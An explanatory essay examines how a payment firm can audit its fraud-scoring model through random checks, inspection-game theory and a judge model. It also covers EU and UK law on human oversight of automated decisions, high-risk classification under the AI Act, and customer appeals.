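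If the inspector always checks the same place, the offender goes elsewhere, but an offender who is just as predictable can be caught. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that the usual solution is therefore a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random with carefully set probabilities.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on an inspection game in which the offender can count the inspector's visits. In the smallest case, the inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the offender will break the rules at most once. If the inspector visits on the first day, the offender knows the second day is safe. Always saving the inspection for the second day would make the first day safe. If the offender loses as much by being caught as they gain from an undetected offence, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability one-third. A payment firm leaves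 a similarly predictable gap if its reviewers use up their 5,000 reviews by late afternoon every day, because fraudsters may discover that evening payments go unchecked.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from fish markets. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly assigned groups of vendors to different inspection schedules and sent mystery shoppers to see who was still selling hake. Vendors caught selling it faced $200 fines, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*.

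Unpredictable inspections cut the share of vendors selling hake by 19 percentage points. Predictable ones cut it by 6 points, which could have been chance. The difference between the two was statistically significant. Vendors also sold more on days and in markets that inspectors did not visit, but this finding is weaker because the agency chose which markets to visit.

The vendors learned to deceive the inspectors as well as avoid them. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or claiming that it had been frozen since August. Inspections reduced visible sales of fresh hake by 18 points, but the fall in all hake sales was smaller and not statistically significant. An agency that counted only visible sales would have overestimated the effect of its inspections. Visiting twice a week also seemed to work less well than visiting once,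 perhaps because vendors learned the inspectors' habits sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Fraudsters may learn more slowly than the fish vendors because they don't see a reviewer arrive. But they can try thousands of payments and learn from each approval or decline. No public experiment seems to have tested how fraudsters respond to random review of approved payments.

Card payments have a long-standing example of random checking. Some card terminals can approve small payments without contacting the bank. Documentation from the payment company PXP describes a limit above which a payment should go to the bank, and an optional counter that also sends one in every n payments there. EMVCo's *EMV v4.4 Book 3 Application Specification*, part of the standard for chip cards, refers to "Random Transaction Selection". Without such a check, a thief who knew the limit could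 avoid the bank's controls by keeping every payment below it.

Random review is unlikely to frighten fraudsters away from the invented firm. If q is the chance of a check, g the gain from an undetected fraud and L the loss from being caught, fraud pays on average whenever

(1 − q) × g > q × L

With 5,000 random reviews, q is about 1 in 2,000. Deterring a $100 fraud would then take a penalty of about $200,000, but a fraudster who is caught usually loses only the use of a stolen card. In *Audit Games* (2013), which gives fraudulent financial transactions as one application, the auditor chooses the punishment as well as the checks, but a payment firm has little power to punish anyone.

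The random checks are worth having because they can show the firm where fraud has moved. Suppose the fraudsters behind half of the 1,800 high-scoring missed frauds switch to payments that score low. The firm still misses 3,000 frauds a day, but the targeted judge now leads reviewers to 720 of them instead of 1,440. A manager who saw only that figure might think fraud had halved. If reviewers used their 2,580 spare reviews on random low-scoring approvals, they would find about 16 frauds a month instead of 9, so the change would take at least a month to show. If the judge read 256,000 random low-scoring approvals and reviewers checked its flags, they would find about 44 frauds a day instead of 25, and the firm could notice within a day or two.

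Research on auditing suggests other ways to keep checks hard to predict. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models audits that check different inputs at different rates. A payment firm could verify a few delivery addresses or device records at random, because fraudsters manipulate these to lower their scores. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compares fixed audit policies with ones that respond to the overall pattern of reports. A payment firm could respond in a similar way by checking more payments of any kind that suddenly becomes common.

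*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that better detection and better targeting matter more than extra audits. It gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls a year and recognises 80% of the faults in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one year and a 69% chance over three years. At the invented firm, a fraud scheme might make 40 low-scoring payments a day. If the judge read 256,000 random low-scoring approvals a day, it would have a 57% chance of flagging at least one of the scheme's payments in one day and a 92% chance within three days. Those figures assume the judge detects the new scheme as readily as old ones. If it can't detect the scheme, only people checking low-scoring payments that the judge did not flag could find it. Using all 2,580 spare reviews, they would come across one of the scheme's payments about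 once every three months.

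## When does the law require a person to look at the individual case?

The random checks and the judge help the invented firm learn how well its system works, but a customer whose honest payment was declined wants someone to look at that payment again. European law treats these as separate duties. It requires some firms to oversee a system as a whole, and monitoring and sampling can meet much of that requirement. It also gives some customers the right to have a person reconsider their own case. Sampling can't satisfy that right, because the customer who asks may not be in the sample. Even if all fifty reviewers spent the day on random declines, they would leave five out of six unread.

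### Overseeing the system under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the amendments of July 2026, mostly sets out what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. How much oversight a firm must provide depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

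Article 14 requires people to check every result for only one kind of system, the kind that identifies people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for police and border control. Since lawmakers required this check for one kind of system, they presumably left it out for the others on purpose.

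A firm subject to Article 14 could therefore use charts and samples to watch for anomalies, but it would also need people who could act on them. Suppose a faulty data feed made the invented firm's model decline every payment from one country. A chart would show the jump in declines within minutes. To comply with the article, the firm would need someone with the authority and tools to switch the model off, fall back on simpler rules and release the blocked cards.

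### Whether fraud scoring counts as high-risk

Article 14 will probably not apply to the invented firm's scoring model. Point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's closed list of high-risk uses, covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. A model that estimates whether a card payment is fraudulent does not assess that, so the firm may not need the exception.

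The exception matters more to a payment firm that also lends. Suppose the invented firm let customers overdraw to complete a purchase. The Commission counts payment services with this kind of credit among the essential services relevant to point 5(b). If one model both detected fraud and predicted repayment, the exception would apply only if fraud detection were its main purpose. A model that did both about equally would presumably not qualify. By contrast, the Commission says that a model intended for fraud detection stays outside point 5(b) even if a lender also uses its output to assess credit.

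| Intended use of the system | Commission's draft position |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting forged documents in credit applications | Not high-risk |
| Detecting fraud, with output that a lender also uses to assess credit | Not high-risk |
| Anti-money-laundering checks | Exception does not apply, but not high-risk unless also linked to and intended for credit assessment |
| Pricing life or health insurance, with a fraud-detection feature | High-risk |

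The fraud exception doesn't cover anti-money-laundering systems (the third row), but most don't need it because they don't assess creditworthiness.

The last row is strict because point 5(c), which covers life and health insurance, has no fraud exception. An insurer can keep its fraud detector out of the high-risk category only if the detector is a distinct system with its own purpose. William Fry reads the draft the same way in *High-risk AI in financial services*. Point 5(c) does not cover car or home insurance.

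The rules are strictest for public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, describes a tool that checks benefit applications for signs of fraud and sends suspicious ones to a human case handler. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk, even though a person assesses every flagged claim, because a flag can delay or suspend someone's benefits. A flag can also delay or stop a card payment, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include card payments.

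The Commission's draft classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose, regardless of human involvement, so hiring more reviewers would not take a system out of that category. By the same logic, replacing reviewers with a judge model would not make a fraud-scoring system high-risk. But the Commission would treat connected models as one system, so a firm that also used its judge model to assess whether customers could repay an overdraft might bring the whole system under point 5(b).

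All this could still change. The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft on 12 November. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

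The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). This is more than a year later than originally planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns firms not to expect a further delay, because lawmakers fixed the date instead of tying it to the publication of technical standards. A high-risk system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Firms that retrain their models every few weeks will want to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

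### Decisions that software makes alone

Data protection law applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the article applies when there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the CJEU reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so the customer doesn't have to object first.

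The invented firm's declines meet the first two conditions because its software makes them without human involvement. It is much less clear whether they meet the third.

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for fraud checks, since fraudsters could refuse it.

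The exception for legal authorisation may cover fraud detection, but the firm would have to find a law that expressly allows the automated decision. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, mentions fraud monitoring and prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions, but the recital does not itself authorise them. A law that only requires firms to monitor payments for fraud may not be enough.

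The remaining possibility is that the automated decision is necessary for a contract. A customer who holds a payment card wants payments to go through in a second or two, and the invented firm would need 100,000 reviewers to check every payment. In joint guidelines from 2018, EU data protection authorities accepted that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical, but they also expected firms to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The argument for necessity is strong for approving and declining payments, but much weaker for decisions a firm makes only a few hundred times a day.

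A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision instead, that law must include suitable safeguards, and recital 71 lists human intervention among them. So where an exception applies, the firm must have someone ready to reconsider any decision when the customer asks, but the GDPR doesn't require people to review every decision in advance.

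The EU is also revising the GDPR. Member states have agreed on a negotiating position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Negotiations with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees on its own position.

### When the score itself is the decision

Many banks buy fraud scores from a card network or a vendor, and the seller could argue that it only supplies a number and the bank decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), and the CJEU rejected it. A lender had turned down a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and received only a general outline.

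The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had reported that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's main reason, which was that treating the score as only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal as the only decision would create a risk of firms circumventing Article 22 and a gap in people's protection.

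This reasoning partly applies to fraud scores. If a bank's software declines every payment above a certain score, the bank draws on that score as strongly as possible. But the decline is then fully automated, so the customer can already use Article 22 against the bank, and the gap that worried the Court is smaller. Some gap remains because the bank may be unable to explain a score that somebody else calculated. The ruling could matter most when a bank closes accounts based on a vendor's score, since ending a contract is one of the uses the Court named.

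The ruling also concerns banks that have a person at the end of the process. If analysts follow the score in almost every case, a customer could argue that the score was the real decision. A customer could argue the same about a judge model whose verdicts the analysts nearly always accept.

### What counts as human involvement

The EU authorities' 2018 guidelines require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. British regulators ask for much the same. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, which discusses hiring, explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

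The invented firm's reviewers see the sampled payments only after the software has approved or declined them, so even those payments remain fully automated decisions. Setting the threshold doesn't count as human involvement in a decision either, because the person who sets it has not considered any particular customer. A firm with a middle band is in a better position if its software holds doubtful payments until an analyst decides, because the analyst can then make a real difference to the outcome.

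Firms can't easily prove that such a review is meaningful. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. If analysts rarely disagree with the score, they might be approving whatever they see, or the score might usually be right. To find out which, a firm could add cases with deliberately wrong scores to the queue and count how many the analysts overturn. It would have to keep these tests away from live payments so that the wrong scores couldn't harm customers.

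### Blocked payments and closed accounts

The third condition of Article 22 is that a decision has a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The factors in the 2018 guidelines are whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a lasting effect, or excludes people or discriminates against them. No regulator or court seems to have settled whether a blocked payment or a closed account meets the condition.

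By these standards, most single declines are too minor to count as a significant effect. A shopper whose card fails at the till is briefly annoyed and uses another card. A decline is much more serious when a traveller with only one card can't pay for a hotel room or medicine. The firm's software may not be able to distinguish these cases. Repeated declines could also add up to a significant effect even if no single one is significant, as might happen to the recent immigrants in the earlier example.

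A closed or frozen account is a much stronger case, because the customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, perhaps for weeks. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act offer some support, although they interpret a different law. They count bank accounts and payment services among the financial services that can be essential, because people need them to participate fully in society.

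A firm that is unsure what the law requires could have a person decide every closure or freeze before it takes effect. Suppose the invented firm's software recommends freezing 300 accounts a day, one for every hundred declines. If each case took half an hour to read properly, the work would occupy 19 of the fifty reviewers. That would be expensive but feasible, so the firm would struggle to argue that the volume makes human involvement impractical.

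Some freezes are too urgent to wait for a reviewer, such as when a thief is emptying an account at three in the morning. The firm could freeze the account automatically for a few hours and have a person decide whether to extend the freeze. The initial freeze would still be a fully automated decision, but it would affect the customer less than a longer one, and the firm would have a stronger case that automation was necessary.

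### The UK's move from prohibition to challenge

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. The old article prohibited significant automated decisions unless a narrow exception applied, while the new ones generally permit them if the firm provides safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO as calling the result "a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

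As safeguards, the firm has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British payment firm no longer has to show that an automated decline was necessary for a contract, but a customer significantly affected by the decision can still insist that a person intervene.

The change also put meaningful involvement into the statute. The same Act amended the UK's rules on data processing by the police. The amended part, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22A uses the same test for private firms. Parliament thus ruled out the defence that somebody clicked a button, but did not specify how much involvement is enough.

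The ICO has tried to fill that gap with draft guidance, which was open for consultation until 29 May 2026. Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the final version that summer. They also point out that the ICO no longer treats automated decisions as exceptional, but expects firms to be able to show that they comply.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors look mainly at the system rather than at individual customers' cases. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have people independent of the developers validate their models, to monitor performance in use and to compare predictions with outcomes. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on proposed AI guidelines for financial firms, which included an inventory of AI uses, testing, monitoring and human oversight, all in proportion to risk.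 Supervisors revise such documents, so firms need to check which version is current.

Statistical monitoring, random release and a probability sample fit these requests well because together they compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. A judge model fits less easily. If the team that built the scoring model also chose the judge, wrote its prompt and decided what information it received, a favorable result from the judge would not count as independent validation. The judge is also a model, so a supervisor could reasonably expect the bank to validate and monitor it.

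This kind of supervision does not give an individual customer the right to have a decision reviewed. A bank could satisfy its supervisor that its wrongful declines are within an agreed limit without responding to any of the customers affected.

### Appeals

Appeals direct human review to the cases where customers think something went wrong. Suppose that each day 2% of the invented firm's 23,000 wrongly declined customers appeal, as do 1% of the 7,000 fraudsters, hoping to persuade a reviewer. That makes 530 appeals, 460 of them justified. At 15 minutes each, they would occupy 17 reviewers. Another 19 read proposed account freezes, so only 14 of the firm's fifty reviewers would be left to check sampled payments, and they could check 1,400 a day instead of 5,000. A firm that ignores these duties when it plans its sampling will promise its managers more precise estimates than it can produce.

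Even if the reviewers got every appeal right, 22,540 wrongful declines a day would remain. Many of the affected customers would have paid another way and forgotten the decline. Others might not know that the payment had failed, for example when a subscription lapses after a declined renewal. EU payment law requires the firm to notify a customer when it refuses a payment and, if possible, to give the reasons and explain how to correct factual mistakes. The notice helps people spot a decline, but most may still not bother to contest it. A firm may also withhold some of its reasons for fear of helping fraudsters, and after a money-laundering report the law may forbid it to explain.

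Appeals are a biased sample too. The reviewers would uphold 87% of them, whereas 77% of all declines are wrongful, and the gap depends on how often customers and fraudsters appeal. The bias is worse when some groups appeal less than others. The recent immigrants in the earlier example account for about 2,000 of the 23,000 wrongful declines, or 9%. If only 0.5% of them appealed, because of language or because they didn't know they could, they would make up 2% of the justified appeals. A manager who judged fairness from appeals would greatly underestimate the problem, and the firm would correct a smaller share of its errors against the people it treats worst.

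A judge model can help with appeals by gathering the customer's records and comparing them with what the customer says. The AI Act would probably not treat this use as high-risk, since the Commission's draft leaves similar tools for complaints about loans outside that category. But where the customer has a right to human intervention, a firm would not satisfy it by letting the model reject appeals, because the rejection would be another automated decision.

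UK customers have also gained a right to complain about how their data is used. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a guide on a Northern Ireland business advice site, gives 19 June 2026 as the start date for the Act's complaint-handling rules. These require an organisation to make complaining easy and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. That is too slow to save a blocked purchase, but it could help a customer whose account is frozen.
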